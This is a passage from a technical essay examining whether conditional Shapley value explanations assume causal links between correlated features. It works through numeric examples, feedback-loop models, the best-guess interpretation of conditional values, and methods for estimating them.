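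A single ordering doesn't imply a causal direction either. Besides the usual ordering, Frye and colleagues describe one that places effects before their causes, which they use to look for discrimination. They simulated two datasets of college admissions in which men and women tend to apply to different departments, some of which are harder to get into. In one dataset, this alone led to admission rates of 62% for men and 38% for women. In the other, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and the rates were 64% and 36%.

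To tell the two situations apart, Frye and colleagues placed department before gender and measured how much gender added to the accuracy of a model trained on each dataset. Gender improved accuracy only in the second. The calculation would make no sense if placing department first meant that a person's choice of department determined their gender. Frye and colleagues interpret equal weights in nearly the opposite way to Rozenfeld. In their view, an analyst who weights all orderings equally has put no causal knowledge into the explanation.

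### Another way to explain each direction

The averaging result also depends on using asymmetric Shapley values to explain each causal direction. Rozenfeld calls them "causal Shapley values" and credits them to both Frye and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues. But the main proposal of Heskes and colleagues is different. They keep all the orderings at equal weight and change the value function instead, so that it uses interventions on the real features. For model B, this gives:

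| | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | 9 | 11 |
| Causal, if X2 causes X1 | 2 | 18 |
| Average of the two | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| Conditional | 6 | 14 |
| Marginal | 5 | 15 |

The average now lies exactly halfway between the conditional and marginal values, instead of matching the conditional ones. This is because, when only one feature is known, intervening on it gives the conditional expectation under one causal direction and the marginal expectation under the other. If averaging the two directions revealed what a method assumes, then in this case the conditional and marginal versions would be equally far from assuming both directions.

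In model A, the causal values are (4, 11) if X1 causes X2 and (0, 15) if X2 causes X1. The first pair is the same as the conditional values. So we can't tell from the values alone whether to read the conditional explanation of model A as a mixture of two causal directions, as Rozenfeld does, or as a correct causal explanation for a world in which X1 causes X2 and X2 does not cause X1.

Rozenfeld makes an exception for asymmetric Shapley values, allowing conditioning there on the grounds that their weights account for the causal paths that aren't real. This works if one feature causes the other and the analyst knows the direction. It doesn't work when a confounder causes both features, as in Rozenfeld's own graph. Neither feature comes before the other there, so both orderings keep equal weight and the asymmetric values are the same as the ordinary conditional ones. In model A they are 4 and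 11, although intervening on X1 would not change the prediction. Heskes and colleagues criticise asymmetric values for this reason. Rozenfeld's exception allows the same values that the argument is meant to rule out.

### More than two features

Rozenfeld says the conclusion holds for any number of features but doesn't prove it. Whether it holds depends on which causal graphs we average over.

One version of the claim is true. For any ordering of the features, we can draw a graph with an arrow from each feature to every later one. This graph allows only that ordering, and it can reproduce any joint distribution of the features. If it is the true causal graph and there are no confounders, a result proved by Heskes and colleagues implies that conditioning on the features that come first is equivalent to setting them. Three features have six orderings, and so six such graphs. The conditional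 Shapley value is the average of the six asymmetric explanations, one for each graph, and the arrow between any two features points one way in three of the graphs and the other way in the other three.

These graphs connect all the features, though, whether or not they are correlated. Rozenfeld describes arrows only between correlated pairs, and averaging over graphs of that kind can give a different answer. Suppose X2 is correlated with both X1 and X3, which are independent of each other. There are two links to draw, each with two possible directions, so there are four graphs. An equal average over them gives the orderings unequal weights:

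| Graph | Orderings it allows | Weight of each ordering |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 → X3 | X1, X2, X3 | 1/4 |
| X1 ← X2 ← X3 | X3, X2, X1 | 1/4 |
| X1 ← X2 → X3 | X2, X1, X3 and X2, X3, X1 | 1/8 |
| X1 → X2 ← X3 | X1, X3, X2 and X3, X1, X2 | 1/8 |

An ordinary Shapley value gives each of the six orderings a weight of 1/6. To illustrate the difference, suppose the features are jointly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two correlations are 0.5. The model is f = 24·X1 and the case is x = (1, 1, 2).

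Any coalition that includes X1 has a value of 24. If only X2 is known, the expected X1 is 0.5 and the value is 12. If only X3 is known, the value is 0, because X3 gives no information about X1. The value is also 0 if X2 and X3 are both known. When X3 is 2, we already expect X2 to be 1, so finding that X2 is 1 gives no further information about X1.

| | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 | Credit to X3 |
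|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | 22 | 4 | −2 |
| Equal average over the four graphs | 22.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

The difference is small, but it shows that the identity doesn't hold for every set of graphs. We could restore it by weighting each graph in proportion to the number of orderings it allows. It's hard to see a causal reason for doing so, since allowing more orderings doesn't make a graph more likely to be true.

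The data also rule out three of the four graphs if there are no confounders. Each of those three would produce a correlation of 0.25 between X1 and X3, which are in fact independent. That leaves only the graph in which X1 and X3 both cause X2, so averaging over the causal explanations that fit the data would give that graph's asymmetric values, which are 24 for X1 and 0 for the other two features. Rozenfeld's description of a superposition is right in that every pair of features appears in both orders equally often, but it doesn't describe an average over plausible causal graphs.

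### Reading the shares as effects

Despite these objections, a narrower form of Rozenfeld's argument still applies to people who interpret the shares as the effects of changing the real features.

When X1 comes first in the ordering for model B, its contribution is 13. Of this, 5 comes from X1's own term in the model, and the other 8 comes from the rise in X2's expected value once we know X1. We can call this 8 an effect of X1 only if we assume that X1 influences X2.

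When X2 comes first, it is credited with 21, of which 6 comes from the value we expect X1 to have given X2. That 6 is an effect of X2 only if X2 influences X1. Reading both features' shares as effects therefore requires each feature to influence the other. An acyclic causal graph can't include both influences, and if a confounder explains the correlation, neither exists.

How much a reader has to assume about causation also depends on the model. In model A, when X2 comes first in the ordering, X1 gets nothing and X2's 15 comes entirely from its own term. Reading those shares as effects requires assuming that X1 causes X2, but not that X2 causes X1.

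Reading conditional Shapley values as causal effects can lead to practical mistakes. In the hotel example of Heskes and colleagues, a conditional explanation gives temperature some of the credit, although the model uses only the season. A hotel manager who concluded that temperature affects the prediction might expect a warm spell in January to raise the predicted number of guests. The prediction would not change, because the season would still be winter.

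Rozenfeld holds that "explainability is about causality", because an explanation should show how the model produced its prediction. If that is right, people will naturally read the shares as effects, and the warning applies to most uses of the conditional version. But the dispute is about arrows between the features, and a model produces its prediction through the arrows from its inputs to its output. Defenders of the conditional version can agree with Rozenfeld about how the model works and still say they are asking a different question, which is what each feature's value allows someone to predict. To recommend against the conditional version altogether, Rozenfeld would also need to show that this question isn't worth asking, and the averaging result doesn't show that.

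## The causal world in which conditioning and intervening agree

Conditional Shapley values use E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], while an analyst who wants the effects of changing the real features needs E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. If these expectations were equal for every coalition S, conditional Shapley values would be correct causal explanations. Asking what kind of world would make them equal is therefore a more direct test of what conditional Shapley values imply than averaging over causal directions.

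### Shapley values based on interventions

Heskes and colleagues define causal Shapley values by putting the second quantity into the ordinary Shapley formula:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Causal Shapley values weight every ordering equally, which makes them more stable than asymmetric Shapley values. For the model that checks whether two independent binary features differ, each feature gets −1/4 when both are 0. If the analyst adds an arrow from X1 to X2 with almost no effect, the causal Shapley values hardly change, but the asymmetric values become about 0 for X1 and −1/2 for X2 because the arrow rules out one of the two orderings.

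For a linear model of two features with mean 0, let a be the rise in the expected value of X2 when someone sets X1 one unit higher, and let b be the rise in X1 when someone sets X2 one unit higher. The causal Shapley values are then

φ1 = β1x1 + ½(a·β2x1 − b·β1x2)

φ2 = β2x2 − ½(a·β2x1 − b·β1x2)

Putting a = b = 0 gives the marginal values, and putting both equal to the correlation gives the conditional ones. For model B, which returns 5·X1 + 10·X2, and the case x = (1, 1.5), the four causal structures of Heskes and colleagues give:

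| Why the features are correlated | a | b | v, only X1 set | v, only X2 set | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 0.8 | 0 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 21 | 2 | 18 |
| Confounder | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Feedback loop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13 | 21 | 6 | 14 |

Marginal Shapley values are right if a confounder produces the correlation between the features, and conditional values are right if a feedback loop does. If one feature causes the other but not the reverse, neither version is right.

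Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when a feature takes its actual value and the other unknown features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change from the resulting shift in that distribution. Marginal Shapley values have no indirect effect. If X1 causes X2, X1's share of 9 consists of a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of 4. In the feedback loop, its share of 6 consists of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 4. The direct effect is smaller there because setting X2 first moves the expected X1 to 1.2, so setting X1 to 1 afterwards lowers the output.

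### A formula for groups of features

The method of Heskes and colleagues requires less than a complete causal graph of the features, which few analysts could draw. The analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group, the analyst also decides whether the correlations that earlier groups don't account for come from a confounder or from mutual interaction, in which the features affect one another. These choices define a causal chain graph.

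The main theorem gives the distribution of the unknown features after someone sets the known ones. It is a product with one factor for each group:

Confounded group: P(unknown features in the group | features in its parent groups)

Interacting group: P(unknown features in the group | features in its parent groups, known features in the same group)

The proof starts by factoring the joint distribution into one factor per group, each conditional on the group's parents, which are the groups with arrows into it. Interventions in later groups don't affect a group's factor, because changing an effect doesn't change its causes. Interventions in earlier groups affect it only through the parents. Setting a parent to a value gives the group the same distribution as observing that value, because the graph has no confounders between groups.

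How the formula handles known features within the group depends on why they correlate with the unknown ones. If a confounder explains the correlation, setting the known features breaks it, and the formula leaves them out. If the features interact, setting some of them changes the rest, and the formula treats the known values as observed.

Suppose X1 and X2 form a confounded group, followed by an interacting group of X3, X4 and X5, and then a confounded group of X6 and X7. If we set X1, X3 and X6, the method first draws X2 from its ordinary distribution, ignoring X1. It then draws X4 and X5 together, given X1, X2 and X3. Finally, it draws X7 given X1 through X5, ignoring X6.

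The formula contains only ordinary conditional distributions, so software for conditional Shapley values needs few changes to compute it. Heskes and colleagues' pseudocode departs from the theorem by drawing the unknown features of a confounded group separately, although a shared cause would keep them correlated. This doesn't change the result for a linear model, but it can for a model that multiplies two of those features.

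Two corollaries follow from putting all the features into a single group, which has no parents. If all the dependence comes from mutual interaction, the formula reduces to P(X_rest | X_S = x_S), so causal Shapley values equal conditional ones. If it all comes from confounding, the formula reduces to P(X_rest), so causal Shapley values equal marginal ones. A third corollary is that conditioning and intervening give the same asymmetric values if the orderings follow the causal order of the groups and the features within each group interact.

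### Why an acyclic graph can't do it

Mutual interaction is a demanding condition, but unless the features are independent, the conditional version can't replace it with an acyclic graph, because no such graph makes conditioning and intervening agree.

Suppose X1 and X2 are dependent. In an acyclic graph they can't both affect each other, so at least one of them, say X2, has no effect on the other. Setting X2 then leaves the distribution of X1 unchanged, whatever the value:

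P(X1 | do(X2 = x2)) = P(X1)

But because the features are dependent, there is some value x2 for which

P(X1 | X2 = x2) ≠ P(X1)

Conditioning and intervening therefore disagree for the coalition that contains only X2, at least for some models that use X1. Confounders don't affect the argument, because it makes no assumption about why the features are dependent.

Features can also be jointly dependent even when every pair is independent. For example, if X1 and X2 are fair coin flips and X3 records whether they differ, any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. To cover such cases, we can list the features so that causes come before their effects. Unless all the features are independent, at least one depends on the earlier features taken together. Setting that feature can't change the earlier ones, but observing it gives us information about them. In the example,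 observing X3 reveals whether the coins match, while changing X3 doesn't affect the coins.

The result is about all models, and the causal and conditional values can agree for one model even if they differ for others. In model A, for example, they are the same if X1 causes X2, although that graph is acyclic. This is because b drops out of the formula for linear models when β1 = 0, so the explanation is the same whether or not X2 affects X1.

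Sijben (2020), in *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning*, compares two models under one graph. X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X2 copies it. When both are 1, the credit to X1 and X2 is:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = X2 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| f = ½X1 + ½X2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 3/8 and 1/8 |

The conditional values are causally correct for one model and wrong for the other, though the features are unchanged. For the model that uses both features, the marginal and conditional values agree, but both are wrong as causal explanations. An analyst therefore learns little about whether either set of values describes causal effects by checking one model or by finding that the two sets match.

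### What the feedback has to be like

For conditioning and intervening to agree on every coalition and every model, any two dependent features must affect each other. This is necessary but not sufficient, because different feedback processes respond differently to an intervention. The simplest loop consists of two equations:

X1 = 0.5·X2 + U1

X2 = 0.5·X1 + U2

U1 and U2 are independent background influences with mean 0 and variance 0.45, and stay fixed for each person. Solving the equations gives features with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, as in models A and B. If we observe that X1 is 1, the expected X2 is 0.8. But if someone sets X1 to 1, only the second equation still applies, and the expected X2 is 0.5.

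The difference comes from U2, which affects X1 through the loop. A high X1 is therefore evidence of a high U2, unless someone has set X1. In the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, a person with a narrow airway may have worse apnoea and gain weight as a result. We can then learn something about the airway from the person's weight, but changing the weight doesn't change the airway. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an intervention cuts the return path and so has the same effect as in a model with a single arrow, while the loop still alters the observed correlations.

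This causes a problem for one step in the supplement by Heskes and colleagues. They justify their result for the loop with a rule that lets an analyst replace setting X1 with observing it. The rule requires that, once we know the value of X1, it makes no difference to X2 whether someone set that value or it arose naturally. In the loop above, it does make a difference. *SCOUT* (2026) gives the formal criterion for cyclic graphs, and two features that cause each other don't meet it.

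The theorem relies on another interpretation of feedback, which Heskes and colleagues take from Lauritzen and Richardson (2002). In this interpretation, the features of an interacting group have reached the equilibrium of a process that keeps updating them. Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2026), in *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding*, develop it for a Gibbs sampler, in which each variable in turn draws a new value from its distribution given the current values of the others.

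With the numbers used here, X1 takes a new value from a normal distribution with mean 0.8·X2 and variance 0.36, then X2 does the same given X1, and so on. In the long run their correlation is 0.8. If someone holds X1 at 1, X2's values average 0.8, as they do when X1 happens to be 1. Every draw uses fresh noise, so an observed value can't reveal any lasting background influence. *Causal Inference from Graphical Models* (Lauritzen, 2013) gives ferromagnetism as a physical example in which intervening has the same result as conditioning.

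A small change to the process breaks the match. Suppose the features update at the same moment instead of taking turns. Each new value is about 0.47 times the sum of both old values, plus fresh independent noise. The correlation can again be 0.8, but holding X1 at 1 now brings the average of X2 to 0.89. For model B, the three kinds of feedback give:

| Kind of feedback | X2 after observing X1 = 1 | X2 after setting X1 = 1 | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
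|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed background influences | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Taking turns, fresh noise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Updating together, fresh noise | 0.8 | 0.89 | 6.1 | 13.9 |

The shares differ only slightly here, but only the process with turns reproduces the conditional values.

Green (2001), in *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, found that conditioning and intervening don't always agree in a reversible process, one that looks statistically the same when run backwards. In a continuous-time process, the random disturbances to different variables must also be independent. If the variables update together in discrete steps, these two conditions are not enough, and the match holds only when the variables don't interact at all. Poole and Crowley (2013) show that the order of updating can change the equilibrium itself. Teh and colleagues note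 that some processes may not settle into an equilibrium after an intervention.

Real feedback also takes time. If a person's weight this month affects their sleep apnoea next month, and vice versa, a graph with a separate variable for each month has no cycles. *Causal inference, social networks, and chain graphs* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Lee, 2018) discusses processes of this kind among people who influence one another. Variables measured at one moment in such a process generally look as if they have hidden common causes, which are the earlier states. Changing someone's weight today has no effect on their apnoea today, so the marginal version would be right for an immediate effect. The conditional version could be right only for a change maintained until the other feature settles.

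Ogburn and colleagues accept equilibrium models for some systems, such as judges who influence one another while reaching a decision. Where there is no such process, they say, an acyclic graph is often a better description. Many common features can't belong to an interacting group. Other features can't change a person's age, for example, so if a model uses age and age is correlated with another feature, conditional Shapley values can't be causally correct for every coalition and model.

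### The marginal version needs a special world too

The same test applies to marginal Shapley values when people read them as claims about the world. They pass it for every coalition and model only if no feature affects any other, the condition *FADO* gives. Setting some features then doesn't change the others, even when confounders make the features strongly correlated.

This world is easier to imagine than a perfectly balanced system of feedback, because an acyclic graph can describe it. A set of symptoms with one underlying disease might come close, as long as the symptoms don't make each other worse. But the condition is still strong, because some features do affect others. For example, age affects education and income, and the season affects the temperature.

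Agreement for one model is also weak evidence here. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* lists the results for models like model A, where each version is causally correct for two of the four structures. For model B, each version is correct for only one.

Another of Sijben's examples mixes confounding with causation. A confounder makes X1 and X2 identical, X3 copies X1, and the model returns X3. When all three are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average. The marginal version gives all of that 1/2 to X3, and the conditional version gives 1/6 to each feature. The causal values are 1/4 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1/4 for X3, because changing X1 would change X3 but changing X2 would do nothing.

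### Salaries, one coalition at a time

The salary example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* shows how far each version can be from the causal one when neither special world applies. There, age affects salary only through education and seniority. The probabilities in the paper give the following results for an older, more educated and senior employee:

| Known features | Causal | Conditional | Marginal |
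|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Age | 69.3% | 69.3% | 39.3% |
| Education | 79.9% | 81.8% | 70.5% |
| Seniority | 58.8% | 78.8% | 58.8% |
| Age and education | 85.5% | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| Age and seniority | 77.5% | 84.0% | 58.8% |
| Education and seniority | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| All three | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The paper lists four coalitions for which the conditional version agrees with the causal one: no features, age, age and education, and all three features. The probabilities imply that they also agree for a fifth, education and seniority, because age makes no difference to salary once we know those two. The marginal version agrees with the causal one for four coalitions: no features, seniority, education and seniority, and all three features.

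The causal order explains most of these matches. In an acyclic graph without confounders, conditioning is correct for any coalition that includes all the causes of its members. Age has no causes in this graph and education's only cause is age, so conditioning is correct for age alone and for age and education together. The marginal version is correct for any coalition that includes every feature its members affect. Seniority affects no other feature, so the marginal version is correct for seniority alone. The coalition of age and seniority meets neither condition, and both versions are wrong for it.

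The largest error in the conditional column is for seniority. About 78% of senior employees have more education, compared with 38% of all employees. Learning that someone is senior therefore raises the expected salary a great deal, even though promoting someone would not give them more education.

Combining the coalitions gives these shares, in percentage points:

| | Age | Education | Seniority |
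|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 14.1 | 25.6 | 11.1 |
| Conditional | 11.5 | 20.7 | 18.5 |
| Marginal | 0 | 31.3 | 19.5 |

The conditional shares are closer than the marginal shares to the causal ones for all three features, but this depends on the graph. If a confounder explained all the correlations, the marginal shares would be exactly right. Even in the graph used here, the conditional version gives seniority about two-thirds more credit than the causal version does, which could mislead an employee who wants to know how much a promotion would help.

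Janzing and colleagues could reply that marginal Shapley values describe edits to a program's inputs, so it doesn't matter whether the real features affect one another. That is fair, but it relies on a distinction between the world in which an explanation would be causally correct and the world it assumes. Defenders of conditional Shapley values can make the same distinction, and say that their values don't assume a world of mutual feedback just because they would be causally correct in one.

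## The view that conditional explanations answer a question about prediction

Someone who knows a bank's credit model in full but sees only part of an application can still guess the score the model will give. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, define the conditional value function v(S) to make this kind of guess. They want v(S) to resemble the actual prediction when only the features in S are known, and they note that the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, a conditional Shapley value is the average amount by which someone revises the guess on learning a feature's value.

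### The best guess from partial information

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, show why this guess is the best one. Let g(X_S) be any rule for guessing the model's output from the known features, and write m(X_S) for the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S]. The average squared error of the rule has two parts:

E[(f(X) − g(X_S))²] = E[(f(X) − m(X_S))²] + E[(m(X_S) − g(X_S))²]

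Among cases with the same known values, g and m are constants, and m is the average of the model's outputs. The differences between the outputs and m therefore average to zero, which removes the cross term from expanding the square. The first term on the right is the same for every rule. The second term is zero if g equals m and positive otherwise, so no rule has a smaller average error than m.

For the two small models, in which X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, the average squared errors across all cases are:

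| Model | Known features | Error of the conditional guess | Error of the marginal guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10·X2 | None | 100 | 100 |
| A: 10·X2 | X1 | 36 | 100 |
| A: 10·X2 | X2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 5·X1 + 10·X2 | None | 205 | 205 |
| B: 5·X1 + 10·X2 | X1 | 36 | 100 |
| B: 5·X1 + 10·X2 | X2 | 9 | 25 |

The marginal guess can even be less accurate than a guess that ignores the known feature. If the correlation in model B were −0.8, guessing the average output every time would give an error of 45. The marginal guess based on X1 would give an error of 100, and the conditional guess would give 36. This isn't a fault in a method meant to describe edits to a program's inputs, but we can't treat marginal values as guesses.

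Good guesses must also be consistent over time. If someone already knows that learning X1 will lower their guess, whatever its value, they should lower the guess now. The marginal version can break this rule. For example, a model that multiplies X1 by X2, again with a correlation of 0.8, has an average output of 0.8, which is the guess before either feature is known. Once X1 is known, the marginal version multiplies it by the average of X2, which is 0, so the guess drops to 0 for every value of X1. The conditional version gives 0.8·X1², which averages 0.8, the same as the initial guess.

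In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues prove that, for models that estimate a probability or an expected outcome, conditioning is the only way to fill in unknown features that both obeys the laws of probability and matches the distribution of the data. Drawing each unknown feature separately, as Quantitative Input Influence does, also obeys those laws, but for an imaginary population whose features are independent.

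The best guess depends on how we measure errors. Aas and colleagues accept that a conditional median might also be suitable, and the median is the best guess if we count absolute errors instead of squared ones. Explanations based on medians would generally give the features different shares. Using squared error is therefore an assumption, but not a causal one.

### The same guess under every causal graph

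A conditional Shapley value depends only on the model, the case to explain and the joint distribution of the features. This is why the guess for model A after learning that X1 is 1 was 8 under all four causal graphs.

We could check this guess without an experiment by collecting many cases in which X1 happened to be 1 and running the model on each. The outputs would average 8 under all four graphs, even when X1 does not affect X2. A calculation that relied on such an effect should go wrong when it is absent, so the matching average is strong evidence against the claim that conditioning assumes causal links between correlated features.

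The joint distribution has to match the population the guesses are about. If a bank starts advertising to students, age and income may become less correlated among its applicants, and guesses based on earlier applicants will be less accurate. Causal knowledge can help anticipate such changes, but guessing about applicants who resemble the earlier ones doesn't require it.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, Feige and colleagues defend conditioning because it avoids unrealistic inputs, which lie outside the data manifold, the region of feature combinations that real cases occupy. They illustrate the alternative by keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling in the rest from other images. The resulting images lie off the manifold, and Frye and colleagues argue that combining pixels this way would be justified only if all the features were independent.

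The best-guess view gives a reason to care about this. Someone who has seen half of a real digit may want to guess how the model will classify the whole digit. The model's output on a splice of two digits doesn't help with that guess, because only completions that could be real matter, in proportion to how likely they are.

### Predictive value across a dataset

The best-guess view also leads to a measure of how much each feature matters across all cases. We can let v(S) be the reduction in average squared error from knowing the features in S. This equals the variance of the best guess:

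v(S) = Var(f(X)) − E[(f(X) − m(X_S))²] = Var(E[f(X) | X_S])

The Shapley values of this function divide the variance of the model's output among the features. In model B, X1 reduces the error from 205 to 36 if it is learned first and from 9 to 0 if it is learned second, so its share is the average of 169 and 9, which is 89. X2's share is the other 116. In model A, the shares are 32 and 68. These global shares are never negative, because someone who learns a new feature can always ignore it. Explanations of single cases can still include negative shares, because accurate information sometimes lowers the guess.

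Covert and colleagues apply the same idea to the real outcome Y. Their measure, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), divides up the improvement in the model's predictions of Y. For a classifier that outputs the true probabilities, with errors measured by the usual logarithmic loss, v(S) becomes the mutual information I(Y; X_S). This is the amount by which knowing X_S reduces uncertainty about Y, and we can measure it in bits. Each feature's SAGE value is then

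φi = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × I(Y; X_i | X_S)

where I(Y; X_i | X_S) is the further reduction in uncertainty from X_i once X_S is known. If Y records whether two fair coins show different sides, for example, each coin gets half a bit.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't distinguish causes from effects. A symptom gives as much information about a disease as the disease gives about the symptom. Covert and colleagues show that with marginal instead of conditional sampling, even a perfect model's restricted versions are no longer the best possible predictors, and the explanations lose their connection with mutual information.

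Their experiments provide less support for conditioning than their theory does. On five datasets, they retrained models on thousands of random sets of features and checked how closely the total importance of each set tracked the new model's performance. SAGE did best on three datasets and second best on the other two. But they drew the unknown features from the marginal distribution to save effort, which they say makes the values reflect the model's mechanism more and the features' information less, so the results can't show that conditional values are better.

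Information theory can also describe a single prediction. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, consider an outcome that is normal with mean X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z are independent. The usual conditional value function gives all the credit to X, although Z determines how precise the prediction can be. Their alternative measures, in bits, how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty. They prove that a feature adds nothing to a coalition for every individual prediction if and only if the outcome is independent of that feature given the coalition.

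*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects ordinary conditional Shapley values to similar statistical tests. Each test checks, for a single case, whether knowing one more feature changes the distribution of a classifier's output. The feature's contribution to v sets limits on the test's expected p-value. Like the result of Watson and colleagues, this explains the contributions in terms of statistical dependence, without referring to causes.

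Gnasso uses a global measure to show that the conditional and marginal versions have different targets. In one simulation, the model is f = 2·X1 + X3, and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8. The conditional importance of X2 is 1.28, because X2 helps to predict X1, while its marginal importance is 0. Across 60 runs with 500 cases each, the conditional method found X2 significant in every run and the marginal method in 5% of runs, so each method detected what it was designed to detect. Gnasso prefers the conditional version for questions about which features carry information about the prediction, and accepts the marginal version for questions about interventions on the model.

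### Good predictors that are not causes

A feature can be very informative without causing anything. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove this with examples about predictive importance across a dataset. In one, an outcome T is the sum of three independent causes, A, B and C, plus some noise. A fourth feature, D, is the sum of the same causes plus its own noise, and D and T have no effect on each other.

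Each cause alone explains 25% of the variance in T, while D alone explains 56% because it reflects all three causes. A linear model that uses A, B and C explains 75%, and adding D doesn't improve it. The Shapley values are about 16.5 percentage points for each cause and 25.5 for D, so D gets the most credit even though it is the only feature that has no effect on T.

In their other main example, a feature C affects two others, A and B, which together determine the chance of the outcome. Someone who knows none of the features guesses the outcome correctly half the time, and someone who knows A and B is right 90% of the time. Knowing only A or only B raises the rate to just 52.5%, while knowing only C raises it to about 82%. C gets 22 points of the 40-point improvement, and A and B together get 18, even though C affects the outcome only through them.

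Ma and Tourani conclude that the size of a Shapley value need not reflect a feature's causal relation to the target. They see no reason to expect it to, because the underlying models learn to predict and aren't guaranteed to learn causes. This supports the view that the values describe prediction, but people who use them that way can still misread them. Removing D, the feature with the largest value, would not make the predictions any worse. A Shapley value averages over situations in which other features are unknown, so it doesn't measure how much worse a complete model would predict without the feature.

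### Estimating the guesses

In practice, nobody knows the joint distribution exactly. Each coalition apart from the empty and full ones requires its own conditional expectation, which means 1,022 of them for ten features. Olsen and colleagues group the ways of estimating them into six classes:

| Class | Procedure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Draw the unknown features from random rows | The known features give no information about the others |
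| Empirical | Draw from rows with similar known features, giving closer rows more weight | The data contain enough similar rows |
| Parametric | Fit a family of distributions, such as the normal, and draw from it | The data roughly follow that family |
| Generative | Train a model to produce realistic values for the unknown features | The model has learned the distribution |
| Separate regression | For each coalition, fit a model that predicts f(X) from the known features | Each model is flexible enough |
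| Surrogate regression | Train one such model for all coalitions, with placeholders for unknown features | The single model is flexible enough |

The regression methods directly use the best-guess result. A flexible model trained to predict f(X) from X_S with the least squared error will approach the conditional expectation, so the analyst doesn't have to model the features' distribution. In simulations, Olsen and colleagues found parametric methods the most accurate when their assumptions were nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend generative methods or regressions similar in form to the model being explained. Regression methods are often slower to train than methods that draw samples, but faster at producing explanations.

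All of these assumptions concern the joint distribution or how well a method can learn from it. The best guess has the smallest squared error, so we can compare two estimates by how well they predict the model's output from the known features in new cases. We cannot use this comparison to distinguish between causal graphs that share a joint distribution.

Aas and colleagues warn that assuming features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They call an explanation wrong when it is far from the conditional values, which they treat as the true ones. Their accuracy tests therefore help an analyst who has already chosen the conditional version, but can't justify that choice, just as the experiments of Janzing and colleagues can't justify choosing the marginal version.

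Gnasso measures how reliable the estimates are. In most of the tests, the method assumes a Gaussian copula, which lets each feature keep its own distribution while the features depend on one another as they would in normally distributed data. Random noise in an estimated guess makes its average squared error too large. To correct this bias, Gnasso makes two independent estimates of the guess and multiplies their errors instead of squaring one of them.

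In the main test, the model is linear and has five independent normal features. With 500 cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of 100 runs, depending on the feature. That is about what chance would produce if the intervals were correct. But when features are independent, the conditional and marginal versions agree, so this test covers only the situation in which the choice between them makes no difference. Gnasso's tests with correlated features, each based on 60 runs, had less encouraging results:

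| Correlation between X1 and X2 | Coverage for X1 | Coverage for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

Gnasso reports that larger samples don't fix the low coverage at a correlation of 0.9. The estimates approach the truth, but the calculated standard errors are too small. In another test, X1 and X2 were most strongly related at low values, which a Gaussian copula can't reproduce. Coverage fell to 80% and 88%. For features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

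These failures matter to anyone who relies on conditional explanations, because the choice of version matters most when features are strongly correlated. But they don't support the charge that conditional explanations assume causation, because Gnasso calculated the true importance in every test from the joint distribution, without specifying a causal graph.

### Three meanings of "assumes"

Whether conditional explanations assume that correlated features cause one another depends on what "assume" means. They do not if it means that the calculation requires causal links. The calculation requires a joint distribution, and analysts who estimate that distribution make statistical assumptions about it. Rozenfeld's statement that conditioning equates correlation with causation is mistaken in this sense.

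The charge can instead mean that some uses of the values make sense only if the features affect each other, which is true. A clinic might want to know which of a patient's test results would reveal most about the score a model will give. The estimates behind conditional values suit that question, whatever causes the results to be correlated. But a patient who wants to know which habit to change needs to know the effects of an intervention. Conditional values are guaranteed to provide those only when the features are independent or form the kind of feedback loop in which setting a feature to a value and observing that value lead to the same predictions.

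A third possibility is that readers supply the causal assumption themselves. Someone who sees that income has a share of −10 may conclude that a higher income would raise the score, although nothing in the calculation implies this. The charge is then a claim about how people interpret the explanation, which neither Rozenfeld's algebra nor a proof that the calculation uses no causal graph can establish. The best evidence would come from asking users what they think would happen if a feature changed.

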